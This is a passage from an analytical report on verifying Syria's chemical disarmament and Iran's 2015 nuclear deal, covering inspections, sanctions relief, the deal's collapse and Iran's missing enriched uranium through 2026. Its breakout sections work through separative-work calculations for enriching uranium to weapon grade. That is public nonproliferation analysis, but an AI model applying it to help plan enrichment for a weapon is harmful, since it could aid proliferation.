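The threat of strikes and Russia's pressure on Assad contributed a lot to the removal of the declared stock. The disclosures since 2025 resulted mainly from a rebel victory, though enforcement helped a little. The OPCW insisted that Syria's legal duties survived the change of government, and the new inspectors could start with its twelve years of unanswered questions. The suspension had achieved nothing with Assad, but it gave his successors something to regain by cooperating. Abdulghany thinks they are cooperating partly to get sanctions eased and obtain money for reconstruction, and Washington announced the day before the July vote that it would take Syria off its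 list of state sponsors of terrorism.

### Was it worth removing only part of the arsenal?

Critics of the 2013 agreement argue that it let Assad choose what to give up. In their view, he handed over a large stock that had become a liability, avoided the threatened American strikes, and kept enough to attack towns his army could not easily take. The United States and Russia then had reasons to call the job finished. In July 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry said the deal had removed all of Syria's chemical weapons, although inspectors were already questioning the declaration. Three years later, a chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people.

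The agreement did not protect these people, but they probably would not have been safer without it. The strikes that Barack Obama planned in 2013 would have avoided the chemical stores, because bombing them could have released the agents. Assad would have kept both the hidden reserve and the 1,300 tonnes. No later attack killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. Fear of American retaliation may be part of the reason, but an army with a few dozen sarin bombs also has to use them more sparingly than one with hundreds of tonnes of DF.

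The critics are right that pressure on Syria fell sharply once the ships had left, although removing the declared weapons did not require anyone to stop looking for the others. By the time the sarin attacks of 2017 showed that the declaration was false, Russia was vetoing every penalty in the Security Council. The United States and its allies could have made better use of the spring of 2014, when Moscow still wanted the operation to succeed and Syria still responded to complaints about its deadlines. They might have got earlier interviews and original records, though probably not the bombs.

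The best argument for the removal is what happened later, which nobody had planned for in 2013. The Islamic State seized much of eastern and central Syria over the next two years, and in December 2024 Assad's army collapsed in less than two weeks. Soldiers abandoned their bases, looters got into some, and Israeli aircraft bombed others. If the 1,300 tonnes had still been there, the new government would have had to secure them with almost no trained staff. As it is, the government has not yet been able to explain what happened to 75 cylinders.

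## 2016 to 2018: Iran keeps the nuclear deal's limits

The JCPOA, Iran's 2015 deal with the six powers, was easier for inspectors to verify than Syria's disarmament because most of its limits were numbers they could check at known sites. In Syria, they had to judge a government's account of weapons it might have hidden anywhere. The JCPOA took effect on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required cuts and the UN lifted its sanctions in return. Iran was within the main limits when President Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal.

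### Limits that inspectors could count or weigh

A country can get material for a bomb by enriching uranium or by extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the deal restricted both. The full text is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. The main limits were:

| Limit | Duration | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years | The number of machines installed |
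| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | 15 years | Readings from instruments in the plant |
| No more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level | 15 years | The size of the stock |
| No uranium at the Fordow plant | 15 years | The plant itself, daily if they wished |
| About 130 tonnes of heavy water | 15 years | The stock and the output of the plant |
| No reactor of the original design at Arak | None stated | The old reactor core, filled with concrete |

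The IR-1 is Iran's first and least productive type of centrifuge. The 5,060 machines at Natanz stood in 30 cascades, which are groups of centrifuges linked by pipes so that each stage enriches the gas a little more. Iran put its surplus machines in a storage hall under continuous IAEA monitoring. It could replace a broken IR-1 from storage only after inspectors confirmed that the machine had failed. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2017), one of its quarterly reports, recorded 124 replacements in about three months.

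Power stations use uranium enriched to around 3.67 percent, and bombs normally need about 90 percent. The 300 kg cap applied to uranium hexafluoride gas, which is about a third fluorine by weight, so inspectors compared Iran's stock with 202.8 kg of uranium. Iran could keep up to 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow but could not use them to enrich uranium.

Iran could also test a small number of more advanced centrifuges. To keep these tests from adding to its stock of enriched uranium, it had to mix the enriched uranium from the newest models back in with the waste, using pipes welded so that neither could be drawn off.

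The unfinished reactor at Arak was designed to use natural uranium and heavy water, a combination well suited to making plutonium. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA (2016) also confirmed that Iran had altered its fuel factory so that it could no longer make fuel for the original design. Iran was to build a modified reactor that produced less plutonium, send all the used fuel abroad, and extract no plutonium for 15 years.

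### From the mine to the centrifuge workshop

The deal also covered the materials and parts that a secret enrichment plant would need, because counting machines at Natanz would not reveal a plant elsewhere. For 25 years, inspectors could follow all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from mined ore, to the plant that turned it into gas. For 20 years, they could monitor the production of rotor tubes and bellows, the fast-spinning parts of a centrifuge. Iran had to declare every existing rotor tube and bellows, along with the machines that made them, and inspectors counted and numbered the parts.

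Seals, cameras and regular visits gave the IAEA what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where controlled material is. If Iran had moved rotor tubes from a declared workshop to a hidden plant, the tubes would have been missing from the inventory. To avoid detection, Iran would have needed a second source of uranium, a second workshop and a second plant, all unknown to foreign intelligence. This was possible, but much harder than hiding a single building.

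Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, before its parliament had ratified it. The protocol gives the IAEA wider rights to information and short-notice visits.

### The breakout calculation

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. American officials said the deal would extend Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Anyone can roughly check this estimate from the number of centrifuges.

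The calculation uses separative work, which measures the effort of sorting uranium into a part with more uranium-235 and a part with less. The formula is:

Separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the weights in kilograms of the product, the waste and the uranium fed in. The lowercase letters are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is lowest for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The result is in separative work units, or SWU.

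Suppose that Iran wants 25 kg of uranium at 90 percent, a conventional amount for one bomb, and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal the amount that comes out, so the feed is:

F = 25 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = about 5,456 kg

This leaves 5,431 kg of waste. V is about 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for natural uranium, so the separative work is about 4,820 SWU. If an IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550 SWU a year and would need a little under 13 months.

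Each machine's output is the least certain part of this calculation. The deal required an agreed procedure for measuring the IR-1's performance, but it limited the number of machines, not their output. Outside estimates have mostly been between 0.7 and 1 SWU a year. At 0.75 SWU the job would take 15 months, and at 1 SWU just over 11.

The growth of Iran's enriched uranium stock is little help in estimating what an IR-1 centrifuge could do. The stock grew by 14.4 kg between 12 February and 14 May 2018, which took only about 67 SWU. At 0.9 SWU a year each, the centrifuges could have done over 1,100 SWU in that time. Iran was either running the plant far below capacity or not keeping most of what it made.

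A stock of low-enriched uranium shortens breakout because much of the work is already done. Raising natural uranium to 3.67 percent takes almost two-thirds of the work of raising it to 90 percent, since most of the unwanted material is removed early. The following times assume 0.9 SWU per machine:

| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3 percent | 4,820 SWU | 12.7 months |
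| Natural uranium | 0.4 percent | 4,260 SWU | 11.2 months |
| The permitted 300 kg of gas, then natural uranium | 0.3 percent | 3,880 SWU | 10.2 months |
| About 980 kg of gas at 3.67 percent | 0.3 percent | 1,725 SWU | 4.5 months |

A stock a little over three times the permitted size would therefore have cut the time to less than five months, even with no extra centrifuges, so the deal had to cap both the stock and the number of centrifuges. With the 123.9 kg of enriched uranium that Iran had in May 2018, the same method gives about 11 months.

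The promised year was therefore about right, but it was not a guaranteed minimum. Iran would have needed extra time to rearrange the pipes between its centrifuges, and still more to build a bomb. But it could have gone faster by reinstalling centrifuges from storage, including some more advanced ones. That would have required breaking IAEA seals, so other governments would probably have known within days. The year was meant to give them time to respond.

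### What the inspectors found

Inspecting Iran became a large part of the IAEA's work. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, said inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in the country, twice as many as in 2013. According to the IAEA (2018), inspectors had put about 2,000 seals on material and equipment, and about half of the surveillance images the agency collected worldwide came from Iran. Verifying the deal cost 9.2 million euros a year, including the wider inspections under the Additional Protocol.

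The readings below come from the IAEA's reports. Those for August 2017 are as given in *Iran sticks to key limits of nuclear deal* (2017) by Reuters, which had seen that quarter's report.

| Date | Enriched uranium (cap 202.8 kg) | Heavy water (limit 130 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Below the cap, no figure | 130.9 tonnes |
| August 2016 | Below the cap, no figure | 126.5 tonnes |
| November 2016 | Below the cap, no figure | 130.1 tonnes |
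| February 2017 | 101.7 kg | 124.2 tonnes |
| May 2017 | 79.8 kg | 128.2 tonnes |
| August 2017 | 88.4 kg | 111 tonnes |
| November 2017 | 96.7 kg | 114.4 tonnes |
| February 2018 | 109.5 kg | 117.9 tonnes |
| May 2018 | 123.9 kg | 120.3 tonnes |

In this period, Iran never enriched uranium above 3.67 percent, never had more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant, and kept no uranium at Fordow. By mid-2018, the IAEA had reported 11 times that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments, according to DiCarlo's *Security Council Briefing on the Fifth Report* (2018).

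In each report, the agency said it was still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material or activities, which was the normal wording for a country under such review. The record shows that Iran respected the limits at its declared sites, but it cannot rule out undeclared ones.

The IAEA's wording about access also changed. In June 2017, the agency reported only that it continued to make short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol. That November, it added that it had visited every place it needed to. In May 2018, it again reported full access but said that "timely and proactive cooperation" from Iran would make such visits easier, a polite complaint about how readily Iran granted access.

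Inspectors also followed up on Iran's plans. In January 2018 Iran told the IAEA that it had decided to develop nuclear propulsion for ships. This worried outsiders because some naval reactors use highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked for details and had received no answer by late February. Iran replied in April that the project would involve no facility for the first five years.

### Two small excesses of heavy water

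Iran twice exceeded the 130-tonne limit on its stock of heavy water. In mid-February 2016 inspectors sealed 20 tonnes that Iran was preparing to export, and on 17 February they found that its stock had reached 130.9 tonnes. The Iran Primer (2016), which reprinted parts of the IAEA's report, shows that the 20 tonnes left Iran a week later.

The second excess was smaller, but Iran had been warned about it. Inspectors measured exactly 130 tonnes of heavy water on 25 October 2016. Amano raised the matter with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation on 2 November, but the plant kept running, and six days later the stock was 130.1 tonnes. The IAEA reported that Iran then said it would ship out 5 tonnes and soon raised this to 11. The shipment left on 19 November, and the IAEA checked it at its destination on 6 December. *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit* (Murphy,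 2017) says the heavy water went to Oman.

Critics thought the IAEA and the Obama administration were too lenient. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank opposed to the deal, pointed out in *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016) that the agency reported the first shipment before verifying how much Iran had sent. The Institute for Science and International Security, another Washington group, called the second excess a violation with no good excuse. Its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* (2016) noted that Iran could simply have poured the surplus into a river.

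The State Department replied that Iran "made no effort to hide" its excess heavy water, according to Trend's *Iran plans to ship out excess heavy water noted in watchdog report* (2016). Iran's representative, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA's Board that Iran did not have to export the excess until it found a buyer. An American diplomat answered that the deal clearly forbade Iran to accumulate more than 130 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran*.

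The deal's text is less clear than either of them claimed. It gave 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs and required Iran to make any excess available for export. But another paragraph ruled out any accumulation of heavy water for 15 years, which is hard to reconcile with Najafi's view that Iran could keep a surplus until someone bought it. The two excesses are best described as minor breaches. Iran exceeded the limit by less than 1 percent each time, and the extra water had no military value while the Arak reactor had no core. Iran corrected both breaches within weeks by shipping the water out, though it did not concede that it had to.

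### How the Joint Commission settled disputes

A Joint Commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union dealt with disagreements about the deal and could clarify the rules where the text was vague. A serious complaint that the Commission could not settle might lead to snapback, the return of the UN sanctions, but most of its work was technical.

One dispute was over whether enriched uranium stuck in the pipes of a plant at Isfahan counted towards the cap. Iran estimated the amount in July 2016, but the IAEA found the estimate too high and asked for a new one. An overestimate would have let Iran keep more enriched uranium elsewhere. In January 2017 the Commission agreed not to count the uranium in the pipes, subject to conditions, and Iran later accepted a figure of 99.9 kg for it. The uranium that did count came to 101.7 kg in February 2017, so including the uranium in the pipes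 would have brought the total to 201.6 kg, just under the cap.

Iran then flushed the pipes with depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Inspectors watched until what came out was no richer than natural uranium. The exemption therefore solved a real problem without leaving Iran a hidden reserve. But the Commission at first kept such decisions secret, which made people suspect it was relaxing the deal. In December 2016 and January 2017, the Commission let the IAEA share nine of these decisions with member states.

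The institute still objected to how both bodies interpreted the rules. Its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* argued that the 11 tonnes of heavy water abroad should count as Iran's, for a total of 135.2 tonnes. This objection was weak because Iran's breakout risk depended on what it had at home. The institute's complaint that the IAEA published too little was stronger. In 2016 the agency reported that Iran was below the uranium cap without saying by how much, so outsiders could not check the claim themselves.

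The Commission also reviewed Iran's nuclear purchases. A country that wanted to sell Iran nuclear equipment had to send a proposal to the Security Council, which passed it to the Commission. The Commission normally had 20 working days to make a recommendation, and the recommendation took effect unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days. This procurement channel gave Iran a legal way to buy what it needed. It also made smuggling easier to judge, because a secret purchase of controlled nuclear equipment broke the rules whatever Iran meant to do with it.

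The Commission also had a role in inspections. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work somewhere, it first had to give Iran its reasons and ask for an explanation. If the IAEA then asked to visit, the two sides had 14 days to agree on how to resolve its concerns. If they couldn't agree, the Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five of its eight members' votes were enough, so the United States, the three European governments and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

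Critics worried that Iran could clean up a site in those 24 days. That was enough time to remove documents or a small piece of equipment, but nuclear material is harder to remove completely because inspectors can find microscopic traces of uranium long afterwards. As far as the IAEA's reports show, no request in this period reached the Commission, so the procedure was not tested against determined resistance.

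### Breaches and omissions

Critics of the deal mostly argued that it allowed too much or left out too much, rather than that Iran was breaking it, so Iran's good record on centrifuges did not address their objections.

The deal's critics most often objected that its limits would expire. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, though without rotors until the end of the tenth year. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first restrictions ended. If the deal had survived, the limit of 5,060 centrifuges would have ended in January 2026.

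Supporters correctly replied that the 300 kg stockpile cap and the 3.67 percent enrichment cap would last until 2031, that some monitoring would continue until 2041, and that the NPT would still forbid Iran to build a bomb. Even so, Iran's breakout time would have started to shrink after ten years. The deal gave governments time to negotiate a further agreement, and whether that was enough depended on how they used it.

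The deal did not exempt military sites from inspection, although it barred the IAEA from using its requests to interfere with Iran's military activities. Iranian officials said publicly that inspectors would never enter military sites. The IAEA said it could go wherever it had good reason to, and reported that it had visited every site it needed to see. It did not publish a list of those sites, so outsiders could not tell whether it had avoided asking for access that Iran might refuse.

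This mattered because Section T of the deal banned certain work useful for designing a bomb, such as some computer simulations and explosives tests, which Iran could do without any uranium. The IAEA's reports stated that its verification covered Section T. But the institute's *Analysis of the IAEA's Eighth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* noted that Amano had told Reuters the agency needed more guidance on how to carry this out. The institute was right about this weakness, because inspectors could count centrifuges but had no comparable way to confirm that nobody was running a simulation. None of this was evidence that Iran had done the banned work.

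The nuclear deal did not cover missiles. Iran continued to test ballistic missiles, and the United States and its European allies objected that some of them could carry nuclear warheads. Resolution 2231 required states to obey most of its restrictions but only "called upon" Iran not to work on missiles designed for that purpose. Iran replied that its missiles were not designed for nuclear weapons and that the wording was not binding. In June 2018 the UN secretary-general asked Iran to consider other governments' concerns carefully, according to the meeting record (UN Security Council, 2018). The tests may have gone against the resolution, but they did not breach the deal, because the six powers had accepted in 2015 that it would leave missiles out.

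### The archive from Tehran

On 30 April 2018, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented Iranian documents that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse that January. He said there were about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs. They described Project Amad, a secret programme to build five nuclear warheads, which Iran halted in 2003. Iran said the documents were fake.

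The archive Netanyahu presented added detail to what the IAEA had already reported. In December 2015 the agency concluded that, before the end of 2003, Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive. Some of the work continued until 2009, but the agency found no credible signs of it after that. The archive did not show that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits on uranium enrichment or centrifuges, or that it had resumed weapons work since the deal.

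They did show that Iran had lied when it denied ever having a weapons programme, including in its 2015 answers to the IAEA. The six powers had also made it easy for Iran to avoid a full confession. Under the deal, Iran had to complete a list of steps to address the IAEA's questions, and the powers then had to propose a resolution to the agency's Board "with a view to closing the issue". The Board closed it in December 2015, although the agency's findings contradicted Iran's denials.

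The decision was understandable, because the powers cared more about limiting Iran's future programme than about making it admit to its past one. But it left inspectors without a complete account of the people, equipment and sites behind the old programme. Iran kept its records in a warehouse, where they could have helped it restart weapons work, whereas South Africa had opened its weapons programme to inspectors and let them burn the remaining records.

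Netanyahu argued that Iran's lies made the deal worthless. Supporters of the deal argued that a government with a hidden weapons archive was the kind that most needed inspectors. The supporters had the better argument about the limits, because inspectors could check them without relying on Iran's honesty. The archive did more to weaken confidence that Iran had declared everything, and it later helped inspectors find uranium traces at undeclared sites. Trump cited the Israeli documents when he announced the American withdrawal eight days after Netanyahu's presentation.

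## 2016 to 2026: sanctions relief and how the Iran deal ended

Inspectors could check Iran's side of the 2015 deal by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium. In return, the other parties promised sanctions relief, which was harder to measure or guarantee. Governments could make trade with Iran legal, but they couldn't order a bank to lend there or an oil company to drill. Iran gained only when private firms decided the business was worth the risk, and those firms knew the sanctions might return.

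### Kinds of relief

Governments can ease pressure on a state in several ways, and some are much easier to undo than others:

| Form | What it does | How a government undoes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Ends the legal measure | Adopts a new one | The EU ended its embargo on Iranian oil in January 2016 |
| Suspending | Stops applying a measure that stays in reserve | Ends the suspension | The UN suspended its sanctions on Libya in 1999 |
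| Waiving | Exempts some trade from a law for a fixed time | Lets the waiver run out | American presidents waived penalties on foreign buyers of Iranian oil |
| Releasing frozen funds | Gives a state access to its own money | Freezes whatever the state has not yet moved | Iran regained oil earnings held in foreign banks |
| Direct aid | Supplies money or goods | Stops the deliveries | The United States sent fuel oil to North Korea |

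The UN sanctions on Iran fell between the first two. The Security Council formally ended them, but snapback could restore them without a vote in favour. The United States relied heavily on waivers because Congress had written many of the sanctions into law and would not repeal them. The president had to renew the main waivers every four to six months.

The two sides also had to agree on who would move first. A government offering sanctions relief wants the other side to take steps it can't easily reverse first, and the other side wants to be sure of the relief before taking them. In 2015 Iran went first. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the Arak reactor's core with concrete, and the sanctions ended only after the IAEA had confirmed the work. But Iran kept its surplus centrifuges in storage, so it could reverse part of the deal too.

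Pauly argues that lifting sanctions should count as a coercive assurance rather than a reward, because it ends a punishment. On this view, the size of the relief matters less than whether the target believes it will last. Richard Nephew, a sanctions specialist on the American negotiating team, told him that permission to enrich uranium was a smaller inducement than Americans think. Iran had assumed for years that any deal would include it, and a similar hint in 2008 "didn't change things for five years". Nephew helped design the sanctions, so he had some reason to credit them. But if he is right, Iran signed mainly to get the sanctions lifted, and a deal that failed to provide that relief would soon lose its value to Iran.

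### What Iran received from 2016 to 2018

Most of the gain came from oil. Iran exported a little over a million barrels a day before the deal and more than two million by 2017. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the economy grew by 12.5 percent in the Iranian year that began in March 2016. The non-oil economy grew by only about 3 percent.

The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use about $50 billion of the assets that the deal unfroze, because Iran had already committed much of the rest. The governor of Iran's central bank put the usable amount at $32 billion. Opponents of the deal often said that it gave Iran $150 billion. The United States separately paid Iran $1.7 billion to settle a dispute over weapons Iran had bought before its 1979 revolution and never received. The first $400 million arrived in cash as Iran freed several American prisoners, and critics called it a ransom.

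Large international banks mostly stayed away from Iran. The United States had removed its penalties for many kinds of foreign business with Iran, but it kept its own trade embargo and its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights. Dollar payments still could not pass through American banks. A foreign bank could also break the remaining sanctions by accident if a customer turned out to belong to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who own companies throughout the economy. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay $8.9 billion for violating American sanctions on Iran and two other countries.

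In May 2016, Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and told them that legitimate business with Iran was now allowed. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, replied in a newspaper article that his bank did not intend to do any new business involving Iran. Levey had previously run the Treasury's sanctions policy, so he knew the risks of such business better than most.

This caution affected Iran's largest purchases. Iran Air ordered 180 jets from Airbus and Boeing in December 2016, but it had received only three when the United States cancelled the export licences in 2018. Iranian officials complained that they had kept their promises but seen little practical benefit from sanctions relief. They were partly right, although the oil income was real and the United States had never promised that banks would lend. Iran's opaque banks and corruption also deterred investors.

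### The American withdrawal

Donald Trump reluctantly renewed the waivers when he took office, on his advisers' recommendation. In January 2018 he said he would not renew them again unless the Europeans agreed to change the deal. The next renewal was due on 12 May. On 8 May he announced the American withdrawal, which did not require a vote in Congress.

Trump had first tried to make Iran renegotiate by threatening to leave the deal. Pauly thinks this could not have worked, because Trump had made clear that he wanted to leave regardless of what Iran did. His government also reconnected the nuclear dispute with missiles and human rights, which Barack Obama had tried to keep separate, and later gave Iran a list of twelve demands.

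The sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November 2018. They also applied to foreign companies, which could lose access to the American market if they traded with Iran. The French oil company Total left a $4.8 billion gas project. The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but most left Iran anyway because they had far more business in the United States.

Britain, France and Germany then tried to build a payment system that the United States could not block. In January 2019 they set up a company in Paris called INSTEX, which was meant to let firms trade without sending money between Europe and Iran. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and a French firm bought Iranian pistachios, the French buyer would pay the German seller, and the Iranian importer would pay the Iranian exporter.

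INSTEX handled only goods such as food and medicine, most of which American sanctions already allowed, and Iran's non-oil exports to Europe were too small to balance the imports it wanted. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023, blaming Iran for obstructing it. Iran may well have done so, but a channel that did not handle oil could not have replaced what Iran had lost.

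In May 2019 the United States ended sanctions exemptions for countries that bought Iranian oil. According to Pauly, Iran's exports fell below half a million barrels a day in 2020.

### Iran breaks the limits

Iran stayed within the main nuclear limits for a year after the American withdrawal. On 8 May 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that it would start abandoning them in stages unless the remaining parties restored its oil sales and banking. The main steps were:

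| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Exceeded the cap of 202.8 kg of enriched uranium |
| 8 July 2019 | Enriched uranium to about 4.5 percent, above the limit of 3.67 percent |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow and exceeded the heavy water limit |
| January 2020 | Announced that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 percent |
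| February 2021 | Produced a few grams of uranium metal and ended the deal's extra inspections |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 percent |
| June 2022 | Removed the IAEA's cameras and other equipment installed under the deal |

Iran had 372 kg of enriched uranium in November 2019 and 2,443 kg a year later. Iran's early steps were small and easily reversed, and it said it would reverse them if sanctions relief was restored. The later steps were more serious and had causes besides the loss of that relief. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the old weapons programme, and parliament quickly passed a law requiring 20 percent enrichment. Iran moved to 60 percent days after an explosion at Natanz. It blamed Israel for both attacks.

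Removing the cameras left a gap in the inspectors' records. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Iran could therefore have built centrifuges that inspectors never counted.

### The attempt to restore the deal

The Biden administration began indirect talks with Iran in Vienna in April 2021. By the sixth round, the negotiators had settled most questions about inspections and sanctions relief. Iran wanted a written commitment that no future American president could leave the deal again. An American official told reporters that this was "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

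Pauly concludes that the United States could not overcome its reputation for going back on its word. This is probably the main explanation, but Iran also increased its demands. By 2022 it wanted the IAEA to close its investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites, and the Europeans refused. Sanctions were also hurting Iran less, because Chinese refineries were buying more of its oil.

A smaller deal in September 2023 showed that released funds can still be blocked. The United States let Iran move $6 billion of oil earnings from South Korea to Qatar, where it could spend the money only on humanitarian goods, and the two countries exchanged prisoners. After Hamas attacked Israel in October, American and Qatari officials agreed to keep Iran from using the money.

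Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from 62 kg in late 2022 to 128 kg a year later, 182 kg in late 2024 and 440.9 kg by June 2025.

### The strikes and snapback

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new talks, which Oman mediated. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Israel attacked the next day, two days before the sixth round of talks, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

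Britain, France and Germany still had the right to trigger snapback, but it would expire on 18 October 2025. The United States had already tried to use snapback in August 2020, and most of the Security Council had ignored the attempt because the Americans had left the deal. On 28 August 2025 the three European governments started the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on steps to restart inspections, but this did not satisfy the Europeans, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

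The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that Iran took no steps to implement the Cairo agreement and formally ended it in November, after the Board passed another resolution.

Russia and China did not accept that the sanctions had returned. They denied that the Europeans had the right to trigger snapback and held that all UN sanctions had ended permanently on 18 October, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Most other Council members disagreed. The Europeans had the better argument on the text, because they were still parties to the deal and had acted before the deadline. The argument against them was that they had failed to deliver the trade they had promised Iran.

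Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of the sanctions, but it did not ensure that anyone would enforce them. The Council's sanctions committee works by consensus, and in 2026 Russia and China refused to recognise that it existed, and it had no chair. In March they held up the Council's monthly programme of work because it included a briefing on the committee. In April they opposed American updates to the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the committee's panel of experts.

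The restored sanctions may still have deterred some companies. In 2025 the World Bank forecast that Iran's output would fall 2.3 percent in 2026 and cited the restored sanctions as one cause, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Parliament Library publishes Iran 2026 outlook briefing* (2026). But American sanctions had caused most of the economic damage since 2018, so Iran had less to lose from snapback than the negotiators had assumed in 2015.

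### Sixteen days of oil sales

On 28 February 2026, after more indirect talks had failed, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked American bases and neighbouring states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil. The United States blockaded Iranian ports. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April.

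The negotiators then argued about who should act first. Iran wanted cash from its frozen assets before it took any steps, according to Iran Herald's *US-Iran talks hit roadblock over Tehran's upfront demand*, but Washington wanted movement on the nuclear programme and the strait first. The Express Tribune's *Iran says $24b assets row stalls talks* (2026) put the disputed amount at $24 billion and reported that American officials feared losing leverage if they released it early.

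Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out its terms. The United States promised to end all US and UN sanctions on Iran. The two governments agreed that, at a minimum, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. They left enrichment and most other nuclear questions to talks that were supposed to finish within 60 days.

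Iran got one benefit immediately, a Treasury licence to sell oil. The licence dated from 21 June and was meant to last 60 days, according to JNS's *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran*. The Treasury revoked it on 7 July, after Iranian missiles hit commercial ships near the strait, and gave buyers ten days to complete their purchases. Gokmen (2026), in *US revokes license authorizing sale of Iranian oil*, reported that an American official called the arrangement "entirely performance-based".

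The United States had good reason to object to the attacks, since the memorandum was meant to end the fighting and reopen the strait. But it had again used the same relief to influence several kinds of behaviour at once. Iran could lose its oil income over a clash at sea, whatever it did with its uranium. Few oil buyers would plan far ahead around a licence that the Treasury could cancel overnight.

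Fighting resumed and the talks stalled. On 1 December Trump said the United States was "not looking for an agreement in any way, shape or form", according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Iran was still offering to reopen the strait within two days if the United States first lifted the blockade and sanctions and released Iranian assets. Iranian consumer prices had risen 88.7 percent in a year.

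### The missing uranium

In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or find another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Before the strikes of June 2025, inspectors visited Iran's nuclear sites almost daily.

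The formula for separative work in the previous section shows why the 60 percent material matters most. Suppose that Iran wants 25 kg of uranium at 90 percent and leaves 20 percent uranium-235 in the waste. It would need:

F = 25 × (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 43.75 kg of 60 percent uranium

Separative work = 25 × 1.758 + 18.75 × 0.832 − 43.75 × 0.081 = about 56 SWU

Starting from natural uranium would take about 4,820 SWU, so Iran had already done almost 99 percent of the enrichment work. The missing stock would be enough for ten such bombs, which matches the IAEA's estimate. About 750 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, each providing 0.9 SWU a year, could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a month. Iran would still have to recover the uranium, run the machines undetected and build a weapon.

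Much of the stock may not have moved, since the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent remains at one site (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants since June 2025 (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026).

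But the agency's inspectors have never been inside a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025. They had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

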